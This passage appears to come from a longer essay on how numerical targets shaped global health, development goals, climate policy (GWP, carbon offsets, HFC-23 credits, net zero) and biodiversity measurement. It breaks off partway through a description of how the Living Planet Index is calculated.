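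Vaccination is much easier to count. A health worker records each dose, and if the vaccine is sound, the record is fair evidence that the child has some protection. WHO's immunisation programme, begun in 1974, covered six childhood diseases and aimed to reach 80 per cent of infants by 1990. WHO and UNICEF estimate that worldwide coverage with three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about 20 per cent of infants in 1980 to about 75 per cent in 1990. Coverage in Colombia, where teachers, priests and police officers joined a national campaign, rose from 9 per cent in 1975 to 87 per cent in 1990.

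Being easy to count was only part of the reason. The vaccines were cheap and reliable, the eradication of smallpox had just shown what vaccination could do, and Rotary International, a network of business clubs, gave money and volunteers to the polio effort. *The WHO and Primary Health Care during the 1980s* (2015) adds that the programme succeeded partly because it paid attention to community participation and education, which critics thought the selective approach had abandoned. Donors could see quick results from immunisation, and those results were real. Hall and Taylor report that annual measles cases worldwide fell from more than four million in 1980 to fewer than 800,000 about twenty years later.

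Counts of vaccinated children became less reliable once money depended on them, an example of Goodhart's law. Gavi, a vaccine alliance founded in 2000, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys supported a figure of about 7.4 million.

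### The case against the interim plan

Newell became the fiercest critic. He called the approach a "counter-revolution" in *Selective primary health care* (Newell, 1988), and elsewhere predicted that it would fail as malaria eradication had, because nobody would be in the villages from day to day. He was wrong about immunisation. But much of his objection was that health services mattered to people in their own right, as a source of power and dignity, which a campaign designed by outside experts could not provide even if it vaccinated every child.

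Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, came to a similar view and considered the two approaches irreconcilable. They saw Alma-Ata as being about a process through which people gain control over their lives, and selective care as being about delivering treatments. They pointed out that Walsh and Warren's criteria did not include whether a service reached the poor. A programme could therefore score well by preventing deaths among families who lived near a road.

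The plan also left out most patients. Unger and Killingsworth (1986), in *Selective primary health care*, calculated that it dealt with only five to eight diseases, nearly all of them diseases of children. It did not cover an adult with tuberculosis or a broken leg. David Tejada de Rivero, who had organised the Alma-Ata conference as Mahler's deputy, was still angry decades later when he wrote *Alma-Ata Revisited* for Perspectives in Health. He blamed agencies that were impatient for tangible results and wrote that GOBI had "contradicted and distorted" the spirit of the conference.

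Supporters of the selective approach reply that the Alma-Ata declaration contained no workable plan to distort. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health quoted in Duke Global Health Institute's *Alma-Ata's Second Act* (2018), calls the declaration "absolutely paralyzing in its beauty" because it gave no road map for putting its goals into practice. Walley, Lawn and colleagues (2008), in *Primary health care*, are much more sympathetic to Alma-Ata but still see its lack of a strategy for implementation and monitoring as a weakness.

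WHO did propose targets, such as that countries spend 5 per cent of national income on health and bring infant mortality below 50 per 1,000 births. According to Cueto, most advocates of the broad approach avoided these indicators, which they considered unreliable, and thought that national averages hid inequality within poor countries. Their complaint about averages was justified, but avoiding the indicators left them with little to show a finance minister, while UNICEF could point to millions of vaccinated children.

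They also lacked money. *Disease in a Debt Crisis* (Kanazawa, 2020) describes a study of more than 600 pages that Mahler commissioned in 1981 from Lee Howard, a former health director of USAID. Howard found that most developing countries put economic or military aims first and had not substantially changed their health plans to suit Alma-Ata. When they did ask donors for health funds, it was often for hospitals and similar institutions. The debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 then squeezed public budgets across Latin America, and later in Africa. Selective care did draw attention and donors away from the broad programme, but many governments had never started that programme, so GOBI could not have displaced it there.

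Evidence on what the broad programme could achieve is thin. Hall and Taylor cite a 15-year study of 40 villages in the Gambia. All the villages had access to vaccination and to maternal and child health services, and some also received a village health worker, a trained birth attendant and regular visits from a nurse. Infant mortality fell from 134 to 69 per 1,000 births in the villages with the extra care, and from 155 to 91 in the rest. These falls are almost the same size, which suggests that most of the improvement came from something the two groups shared. When supervision of the extra care weakened after 1994, infant mortality rose to 89 in the villages that received it and fell to 78 in the others. Hall and Taylor take this as a sign that the extra care had been working. They may be right, but death rates in a few dozen villages can change a good deal by chance.

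The critics were right that the interim plan would last. Appiah-Agyekum (2020) interviewed 19 primary health care managers in Ghana for *Primary healthcare implementation in practice*. Official policy there still followed Alma-Ata, but the managers described separate disease programmes that donors largely controlled. They said that GOBI and its successors had sped up improvements in maternal and child health but had done little for water, sanitation or the supply of essential drugs. One district director said of the staff, "we are just cogs in a wheel!" Most of the managers still preferred the selective approach, because they thought Ghana could not afford a comprehensive one. Nineteen interviews cannot show how well either approach works, but they help to explain why a temporary plan became permanent. By then donors, budgets and jobs were organised around it, and the money for the comprehensive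 system had never arrived.

### Eight goals for 2015

In September 2000, world leaders adopted the UN Millennium Declaration, which covered peace, human rights and democracy as well as poverty. UN officials then drew up a shorter list, the eight Millennium Development Goals, with numerical targets mostly due in 2015. One target was to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds from its 1990 level. *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* (Walraven, 2019) suggests that the health goals followed the selective approach. The goals dealt with child and maternal deaths, HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and had no target for building a health system.

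New money followed the goals and the alarm over AIDS. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* (van Olmen, Marchal and colleagues, 2012) counts more than 70 new global health initiatives, many aimed at particular diseases, and reports that resources for global health more than doubled. The new programmes soon ran short of nurses and working clinics, which were part of what the Alma-Ata declaration had called for. Several of the funds then began paying to strengthen health systems, though mostly in ways that served their own programmes.

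*The Power of Numbers* (2014), by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein, summarises the project of the same name, the fullest study of how the goals affected policy. In eleven case studies, the project's researchers examined what governments and campaigners had been working towards before 2000 and what happened to those agendas once there was a target. Subjects such as HIV and maternal deaths gained attention and money, while others, such as employment and hunger, gained much less. The researchers also found that the goals changed what people meant by development. Ideas about rights, inequality and the structure of economies gave way to a list of basic needs that separate technical programmes could meet.

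Gender equality is the clearest example. At a UN conference in Beijing in 1995, governments agreed on twelve areas of concern, including violence against women, poverty and women's part in decision-making. The third Millennium Goal was to "promote gender equality and empower women", but its only target was to end the gap between girls and boys in school enrolment. UN statisticians also tracked women's share of paid jobs outside farming and of seats in parliament, but there was no target for either. The ratio of girls to boys in school is a poor proxy even for education, because it improves when boys drop out. A country could reach the target without doing anything about domestic violence or women's right to own land.

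Other targets changed earlier promises less visibly. In 1996 governments had promised to halve the number of hungry people, but the Millennium Goals set a target of halving the proportion. If the population grows by 40 per cent, halving the proportion reduces the number by only 30 per cent. Access to reproductive health care, which governments had promised at a conference in Cairo in 1994, was missing from the original list of targets, and the UN added it only in 2007. The next year Walley and colleagues observed that family planning was no longer a global priority, although it was one of the most cost-effective measures for the health of mothers and children. This is a loss in the strict sense, because people had been working on family planning before.

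The gains were also very large. In *Change of Pace* (2017), John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen projected the rates of progress from before the goals forward to 2015. They estimated that between about 21 million and about 30 million more people survived than would have if those trends had continued, depending on which earlier years they used as the baseline. Roughly two thirds of these people lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Progress on hunger, schooling, water and sanitation was more mixed.

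McArthur and Rasmussen do not claim that the goals saved all these people. Effective HIV drugs became much cheaper in the same years and many African economies grew faster, so some of the acceleration would probably have happened anyway. One of the Power of Numbers studies expressed doubt that the child mortality goal itself had done much to reduce child deaths. The case studies can show that a subject lost attention, but not how much harm followed. As in the multitask example, whether the goals did more good than harm depends on how much new effort they attracted and how much existing effort they diverted. They probably did more good in health, where funding more than doubled, even if they account for only a small part of the lives saved. For gender equality, it is hard to find a comparable gain to offset what they left out.

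### One hundred and sixty-nine targets

When governments negotiated a successor, they refused to narrow the agenda in the same way. Campaigners lobbied to include their causes that had been left out in 2000, and the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 ran to 17 goals and 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. They include universal health coverage, decent work and inequality within countries. The gender goal alone has nine targets, including ones on violence, child marriage, unpaid housework and access to land.

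The United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, 36 per cent of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend were on track or making moderate progress. Another 49 per cent were moving too slowly, and 15 per cent had fallen below their 2015 level. None of the gender equality targets was on track. *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), from the UN-backed research network SDSN, projects that the world will meet only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030.

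These figures are weaker evidence against broad agendas than they look. The years since 2015 brought a pandemic, more wars and rising debt, and aid from rich countries fell by 23 per cent in 2025 alone. Many of the new targets are also harder to reach than the old ones, which tended to address problems with a known treatment. Some of the more concrete targets have still seen substantial progress. Nearly a billion more people have safely managed drinking water than in 2015, and new HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024. The negotiators also continued to rely on measurable indicators. Only half of these had data in 2015, and nearly all do now.

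They had declined to choose among the targets, which left the choice to each government. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had mainly changed how officials talk about development. New laws and changes in spending were rare, and governments tended to stress the goals that matched what they were already doing.

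## How climate policy came to count tonnes of carbon dioxide, 1985 to 2026

Governments built climate treaties and markets on one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. They later avoided this kind of choice with the Sustainable Development Goals. The environmental movement of the 1970s had broader concerns. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and business people, modelled population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution as one system. In the same year, the first UN conference on the environment, in Stockholm, agreed a declaration whose first principle claimed a right to a decent environment and condemned apartheid. American campaigners against toxic waste saw pollution as a matter of justice. A 1987 study by the United Church of Christ found that race predicted the location of hazardous waste sites better than income did.

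The debate over energy policy was partly about how much people in rich countries should consume. *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a UN commission led by Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, described a path on which industrial countries would halve their energy use per person so that poor countries could use more.

Climate change was one item on this long list. In October 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned that the other greenhouse gases combined were becoming about as important as carbon dioxide, and advised governments to start considering a treaty. In 1988, a conference in Toronto proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. By then, diplomats had a recent success to copy, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

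### A narrow measure that worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Negotiators compared them by ozone-depleting potential:

ozone-depleting potential = ozone destroyed by 1 kg of a chemical / ozone destroyed by 1 kg of CFC-11

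CFC-11 therefore scores 1, CFC-115 scores 0.6 and halon-1301 scores 10. A government multiplies its country's production of each chemical by that chemical's score and adds up the results within each group. A country could make more of one CFC if it made less of another, but it could not offset CFCs against halons.

The measure suited the problem because the treaty dealt with one kind of harm, and it was known how these chemicals caused it. Few companies made them, so inspectors had few factories to check, and substitutes were available or being developed. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of poorer members. Governments could also tighten the limits in response to regular scientific reviews. The original treaty would only have halved CFC production by the end of the 1990s, but by 1992 rich countries had agreed to stop it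 by 1996.

That decision removed much of the risk in using a common unit. An error in the score for CFC-115 matters while countries are trading one CFC for another, but not once they have to end production of every CFC. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Ozone-depleting potential did not account for warming. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals, score zero because they do not harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs also warm the planet, so phasing them out had helped the climate. *Strengthening The Montreal Protocol*, a law article written before the treaty's twentieth anniversary, argued that a tougher version might cut greenhouse gases by more than the climate treaty of the time. Governments added HFCs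 to the Montreal Protocol in 2016.

### How much carbon dioxide is a tonne of methane worth?

Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cattle, rice fields, forests and factories, and no government could plan to end all these emissions within ten years. Negotiators still wanted a single total for emissions. According to Donald MacKenzie's essay *The political economy of carbon trading* in the London Review of Books, economists favoured making emissions costly because they doubted both voluntary restraint and governments' ability to choose the right technologies. Setting a single price for several gases requires a common unit, and so an exchange rate between the gases.

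The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, offered one in its first report in 1990. Global warming potential (GWP) compares the heat that a kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen number of years with the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period:

GWP(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ *RF*gas(*t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᴴ *RF*CO₂(*t*) d*t*

Here *RF* is radiative forcing, the extra energy the gas keeps in the atmosphere at time *t*, and *H* is the time horizon. Multiplying tonnes of a gas by its GWP gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In a presentation to climate negotiators, Fuglestvedt (2014) warned that people often misunderstand the measure because it does not include the climate's response to the extra energy.

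The choice of horizon greatly affects how methane compares with carbon dioxide. Methane traps far more heat but breaks down in about twelve years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A longer horizon therefore adds years in which carbon dioxide is still warming the planet but the methane is gone.

| GWP of methane | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
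| Second IPCC report (1995) | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Latest IPCC report (2021), fossil sources | 82.5 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| Latest IPCC report (2021), other sources | 79.7 | 27.0 | 7.2 |

The latest figures come from the IPCC's chapter on the Earth's energy budget, and the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains which 100-year value to use for each source of methane. Methane from coal, oil and gas has a slightly higher value because it turns into carbon dioxide containing carbon that was previously underground.

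Suppose a company can afford either to stop a leak of one tonne of fossil methane or to avoid 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years, the methane counts as about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company should cut the carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, it counts as more than 80 tonnes, so the company should fix the leak. Which horizon is right depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with warming after that, so better measurement can't settle it.

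The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, measured GWP over 100 years. The IPCC has since acknowledged that there is no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other periods. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, suggest that negotiators may have picked it partly because it was the middle of three options. They also modelled the economic damage from a pulse of each gas, then found the discount rate (the rate at which future damage loses value each year) that would give the same exchange rate between the gases as the GWP. The discount rate was 3.3 per cent for 100 years and 12.6 per cent for 20 years.

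At a discount rate of 3.3 per cent, damage that happens in 50 years counts for about a fifth as much as the same damage today, and at 12.6 per cent it counts for less than a three-hundredth. On this evidence, the 100-year horizon was easier to defend than its casual origin suggests, although people who fear abrupt and irreversible changes soon have a separate reason to prefer 20 years.

*Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009) treats the exchange rate between greenhouse gases as something people had to construct before a carbon market could exist. This kind of commensuration leaves out differences that some people think matter most. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected to adding methane from subsistence farmers' rice fields to carbon dioxide from cars in rich countries, because the methane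 came from growing food and the carbon dioxide often came from luxury. A more accurate GWP for methane would not have answered their objection, since it would still have ignored that difference.

Two sets of emissions with the same GWP total still do not produce the same warming over time, as the IPCC (2007) noted. Sarofim and Giordano find that a century after a pulse of each gas, methane's effect on temperature has fallen to 4 per cent of its peak, and carbon dioxide's to 51 per cent. But they cite economic models in which changing the value assigned to methane makes little difference to the cost of climate policy. Most methane cuts are either cheap enough to make sense at any of the usual values, such as capturing gas from landfills, or too expensive to make sense at any of them, such as reducing emissions from livestock. The choice of value therefore matters less for the total global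 cost than for particular groups, such as cattle farmers.

### Paying factories for their waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol applied the 100-year values to six gases or families of gases. Rich countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), they could buy credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project had kept out of the air.

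The mechanism was meant to help poor countries build low-carbon energy systems. In *The CDM*, Wara (2008) found that about 60 per cent of the projects were for renewable energy, but they accounted for only 28 per cent of the expected credits. About a third of the expected credits came from 22 projects that dealt with industrial waste gases.

Nineteen of these destroyed HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that had replaced CFCs. The GWP of HFC-23 was 11,700, so a factory that burned one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits. At about €10 each, the credits were worth €117,000, while destroying the gas cost about €2,950. A typical plant produced three kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of refrigerant. Each kilogram of refrigerant therefore brought in about €3.42 in profit from credits, and sold for about €1.60.

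A factory could therefore earn more from its waste than from its product, and had a reason to make more of both. To limit this risk, the CDM's board admitted only plants that were already operating, based their credits on output between 2000 and 2004, and counted waste only up to 3 per cent of production. DuPont, which had cut its own waste to 1.3 per cent in the United States, wanted the board to apply that limit to every plant. The board refused, and the nineteen plants later reported an average of 2.99 per cent.

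Output at participating plants also grew by 50 per cent during the baseline period, while market analysts had predicted 33 per cent. Wara considered this circumstantial evidence, since demand for refrigerant might explain it. The evidence in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) was stronger. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it, and their total refrigerant output seemed to follow the CDM's rules.

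The credits may not have raised emissions overall. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out that the baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, so plants also destroyed gas for which they received no credits. In their middle scenario, twelve plants received undeserved credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 but destroyed another 5,941 tonnes without credit. These amounts nearly cancel out, but that result depends on a guess about what the plants would otherwise have emitted. Under other assumptions, the rules either credited about 8,000 tonnes too many or saved an extra 34,000.

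The waste of money is much clearer. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year. The nineteen plants expected nearly 82 million credits a year, worth more than €800 million at €10 each. China taxed this income at 65 per cent. The European Union stopped companies in its carbon market from using the credits after April 2013.

The problem was that the scheme paid the same price for every tonne, even though tonnes from HFC-23 cost a tiny fraction of that price to eliminate. HFC-23 was still worth tackling, and the multiplier was not too high. By 2007 the IPCC's estimate had risen to 14,800, so each credit stood for slightly more warming than the rules assumed. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* proposed ending the overpayment and giving a larger role to the Montreal Protocol, which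 was already phasing out the refrigerant. The 2016 amendment to that treaty required members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

HFC-23 emissions remained a problem after the credits ended. Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, measured the gas in the atmosphere and found that emissions reached a record in 2018, although the reported measures in China and India should have eliminated nearly all of them.

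### From two degrees to net zero

The two-degree limit goes back to the economist William Nordhaus, who remarked in the 1970s that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range observed over the last several hundred thousand years. European environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996, and the UN climate talks did the same in 2010. Small island states, the countries most threatened by rising seas, campaigned for 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed governments to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

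Both figures are political judgements about how much harm to accept, not points at which the climate suddenly becomes dangerous. The lower one is in the treaty largely because countries with little power insisted on it.

A temperature is closer to what people worry about than a tonne of gas, but no government controls the world's temperature. Around 2009, several research groups supplied the missing link when they showed that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, and very little on when they emitted it. The IPCC's best estimate is

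warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × total emissions in billions of tonnes / 1,000

Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed budget of carbon dioxide. Warming continues as long as emissions are above zero, even if they are falling. This is the basis of net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean reaching net zero carbon dioxide by about 2050, and Britain wrote a 2050 target into law the next year. By the end of 2021, countries with about nine tenths of the world's economic output had announced net-zero targets.

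This target had a much stronger scientific basis than the 20 per cent chosen at the Toronto conference. But the formula doesn't work for methane, because steady methane emissions keep the temperature roughly level instead of raising it. Some scientists therefore prefer GWP*, which treats a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions like a single release of carbon dioxide. Critics reply that GWP* lets a country with a large, stable cattle herd report almost no warming from the herd. This dispute, which Rice (2025) takes up in *A "controversial" methane metric?*, is again partly about fairness.

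Because targets were for net emissions, a company could now plan to keep emitting and buy offsets, which are credits for reductions or removals elsewhere.

### What an offset is worth

A project that prevents emissions earns credits according to

credits = emissions expected without the project − actual emissions

A carbon offset project earns credits for the difference between the emissions expected without it and its actual emissions. Auditors can measure the actual emissions, but the expected emissions have to be estimated because nobody can observe them. A high estimate gives the seller more credits to sell, and the buyer, who wants cheap credits, has little reason to object.

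Chinese gas-fired power stations are an example. They emit about 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, against 0.92 for an ordinary coal plant, so building one instead of a coal plant reduces emissions. Developers applied for credits on the grounds that coal was cheaper. But Wara reports that the Chinese state had already backed a pipeline and planned 23 such stations, partly to reduce air pollution, and that the stations in the coastal provinces had contracts to pay for the gas whether they used it or not. Many of the stations would probably have been built anyway. If so, their credits let buyers in Europe emit more but did not reduce emissions in China.

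Probst and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of 2,346 carbon crediting projects and 51 studies of similar schemes that did not sell credits in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024). They chose studies that compared each project with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. The projects had produced credits for almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions.

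| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Better management of American forests | No significant reduction |

The notorious HFC-23 projects did best because, although the factories had exploited the rules, most would have released the gas without the credits. Most of the Chinese wind farms would have been built anyway. The average covers only the kinds of project that researchers have studied carefully, which account for about a fifth of all credits. In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025), a similarly bleak review of 25 years of research, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi argue that the failures come from problems built into offsetting, and that better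 rules are unlikely to fix most of them.

### Carbon tunnel vision

Critics of the focus on emissions call it carbon tunnel vision. In *The problem with decarbonization tunnel vision*, Sutoris (2024) argues that cutting emissions has become almost a synonym for protecting the environment. Biodiversity loss, particulate air pollution and groundwater depletion get less attention, although they have separate causes. Sutoris also points to cobalt mining for electric car batteries, which has harmed people and land in the Congo and could continue in a net-zero world.

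Auden Schendler, who spent decades working on corporate sustainability, argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that companies win praise as leaders for counting and reducing their own emissions, and can then avoid the political work of changing the energy system. Some fund politicians who oppose climate laws. Even a 30 per cent cut in a large corporation's footprint, which is very hard to achieve, would barely affect the climate. Schendler thinks this focus on companies' own emissions suits the oil industry, and notes that BP's public relations advisers promoted the personal carbon footprint calculator.

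Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who accepts that people are warming the planet, goes further in *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023). He describes "climatism", an ideology whose adherents explain wars, migration and disasters mainly by climate change and so treat stopping it as the aim that every other policy must serve. Sutoris wants a more radical environmental politics, while Hulme wants climate weighed more equally against other political aims, but both think a focus on one number has crowded out questions that people should argue about openly.

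British car taxes are a clear example of how focusing on carbon dioxide can harm other environmental goals. In 2001 the government tied the annual tax on new cars to their carbon dioxide emissions. This favoured diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per mile than similar petrol cars but, at the time, produced much more nitrogen oxide and soot. Diesel's share of new cars rose from 14 per cent in 2000 to about half in 2012, which set back officials' decades-long effort to clean up city air. Manufacturers made the problem worse by designing cars that did well in emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

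Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*, examined national pledges to restore 350 million hectares of forest. About 45 per cent of the promised area was to be plantations, often of a single fast-growing species such as eucalyptus or acacia. Plantations support much less wildlife than natural forests, and because owners harvest them every ten years or so, most of the carbon soon returns to the air. Lewis and colleagues calculated that natural forest over the whole area would store 42 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, compared with about one billion for plantations.

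Plantations are therefore a poor choice even for someone who cares only about carbon. Governments were counting hectares of trees, and a careful count of carbon over a century would have favoured natural forests. In other places, storing more carbon does conflict with protecting species. Abreu and colleagues (2017), in *The biodiversity cost of carbon sequestration in tropical savanna*, studied part of Brazil where people had suppressed natural fires and trees had spread. The land stored more carbon, but areas that turned into forest lost 27 per cent of their plant species and 35 per cent of their ant species. More accurate carbon accounting would make suppressing fires there look better, despite these losses.

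### Why many people defend the number

Carbon dioxide is the main physical cause of global warming, and the warming cannot stop until net emissions of the gas fall to about zero. That makes those emissions an unusually good measure. By contrast, the ratio of girls to boys in school could reach its target without much improvement in women's lives. Critics who want a broader climate agenda would still need to include cutting carbon dioxide.

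Many of the neglected harms also come from the same sources as carbon dioxide. Closing a coal power station, for example, reduces both carbon dioxide and soot. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the measured and unmeasured tasks then complement each other, so a strong incentive for one promotes both. The tasks compete in the cases of diesel cars and savannas. A government can prevent much of the damage without giving up its carbon target if it keeps separate limits on air pollution and protects particular habitats.

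Weaker parties have also used numerical targets to hold stronger ones to account. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the campaign group Urgenda had won, requiring the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by 2020. A court would have struggled to enforce a general duty to live in harmony with nature. In 2021 another Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned that order in 2024, ruling that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but that the court could not set the percentage. Without an agreed number for individual companies, the duty was much harder to enforce.

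It is less clear how much the targets have changed emissions. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a 2025 release from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), notes that projections of warming this century have fallen since the Paris Agreement, from 3–3.5°C. UNEP's latest projection for current policies is 2.8°C. According to its *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but solar and wind power have also grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Policy helped make them cheap, and they might have spread more slowly without targets, but the targets cannot be credited with the whole fall in projected warming.

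### Bill Gates and a different measure

In late October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, Bill Gates published *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. Gates had spent billions on clean energy and global health. He wrote that climate change was serious, especially for the poorest people, but would not end civilisation. Too much focus on near-term emissions goals, he argued, was taking resources from better ways of improving lives. He wanted governments to judge climate policy by its effect on human welfare more than on temperature.

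One of his examples was a poor country that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, and then saw harvests collapse and food prices soar. He also cited research from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, in which projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half once expected economic growth in poor countries was included. He argued that health and prosperity were the best protection against a warmer climate. He still supported bringing emissions to zero, mainly by making clean technologies as cheap as the ones they replace.

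President Trump said he had won the war on the climate change "hoax" and that Gates had admitted he was wrong. Gates called this a gigantic misreading. The economist Jeffrey Sachs called the memo vague and confusing, and saw no need to set poverty reduction against climate action. The climate scientist Michael Mann accused Gates of relying on technology and playing down the threat. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health, agreed that the UN talks should focus on well-being but thought it unrealistic to assume that clean technology would advance faster while everything else stayed the same.

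Gates told reporters that he would accept an extra tenth of a degree of warming to get rid of malaria. *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* (Eco-Business, 2026) reports that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Many people would accept that trade, but nobody can offer it, because money that a government saves by weakening its climate policy need not go to malaria. In 2025 rich countries were also cutting health aid.

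His proposal also doesn't return to the broad concern of the 1970s, because the measure of progress he suggested, the UN's Human Development Index, combines only income, schooling and life expectancy. Like the Millennium Goals, it can improve while forests disappear. Measuring welfare also raises the same problem with time as GWP. A year's improvement in health shows up at once, while carbon dioxide does harm for centuries, so anyone who combines the two has to decide how much to discount harm to people who will live later. His argument is strongest where a small cut in emissions does great harm to poor people now, as the fertiliser ban did. It gives little reason to weaken policy on coal power in rich countries.

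### Where the limits stand in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The largest fall was in oil, probably because of the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles also held emissions down by meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Total carbon dioxide emissions are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of peat fires and the loss of forests. The remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at this rate.

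UNEP concluded in October that warming will exceed 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions totalled 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Even on the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Governments' current pledges would cut them by between 11 and 15 per cent.

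The 1.5°C figure has therefore changed from a limit to stay under into a level to return to. UNEP has changed its benchmark accordingly. It now compares pledges with a path on which deep cuts start in 2025, because the earlier path assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened. Under the most ambitious pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new path, compared with 25 billion above the old one.

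## How the variety of life became an index and a share of land, 1992 to 2026

Nature conservation has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, which defines biological diversity, now usually called biodiversity, as the variability among living organisms, including "diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems". The treaty also committed governments to using nature sustainably and sharing the benefits of its genetic resources fairly.

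These three kinds of variety can change in different directions. A river restocked from a single hatchery may hold more salmon than before but less genetic variety. If the same few weeds spread to every city, each city gains plant species while the cities become more alike. Even counting species involves a judgement. A count gives the loss of New Zealand's tuatara, the only survivor of an ancient order of reptiles, the same weight as the loss of one beetle among hundreds of similar ones.

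### An average of animal populations

In 1997 the conservation organisation WWF set out to measure the world's biodiversity with a single figure, the Living Planet Index. *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the index's makers restricted it to vertebrates because they could find very little data on plants, fungi or invertebrates. Vertebrates make up less than 5 per cent of described species. The first edition, in 1998, showed a fall of 32 per cent since 1970, and WWF found that the public responded better to the index than to its other messages. From the mid-2000s governments also used it to track progress under the convention.

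Researchers now calculate the index in five steps:

1. They collect counts of one species in one place, made by the same method in at least two years. Each such series is a "population".
2. They fill the gaps between counts with estimates and work out each population's rate of change from one year to the next, *d*ₜ = log₁₀(*N*ₜ / *N*ₜ₋₁), where *N* is the number of animals.
3. They average these rates across the populations of each species, and then across the species in each group, such as the birds of one large region.
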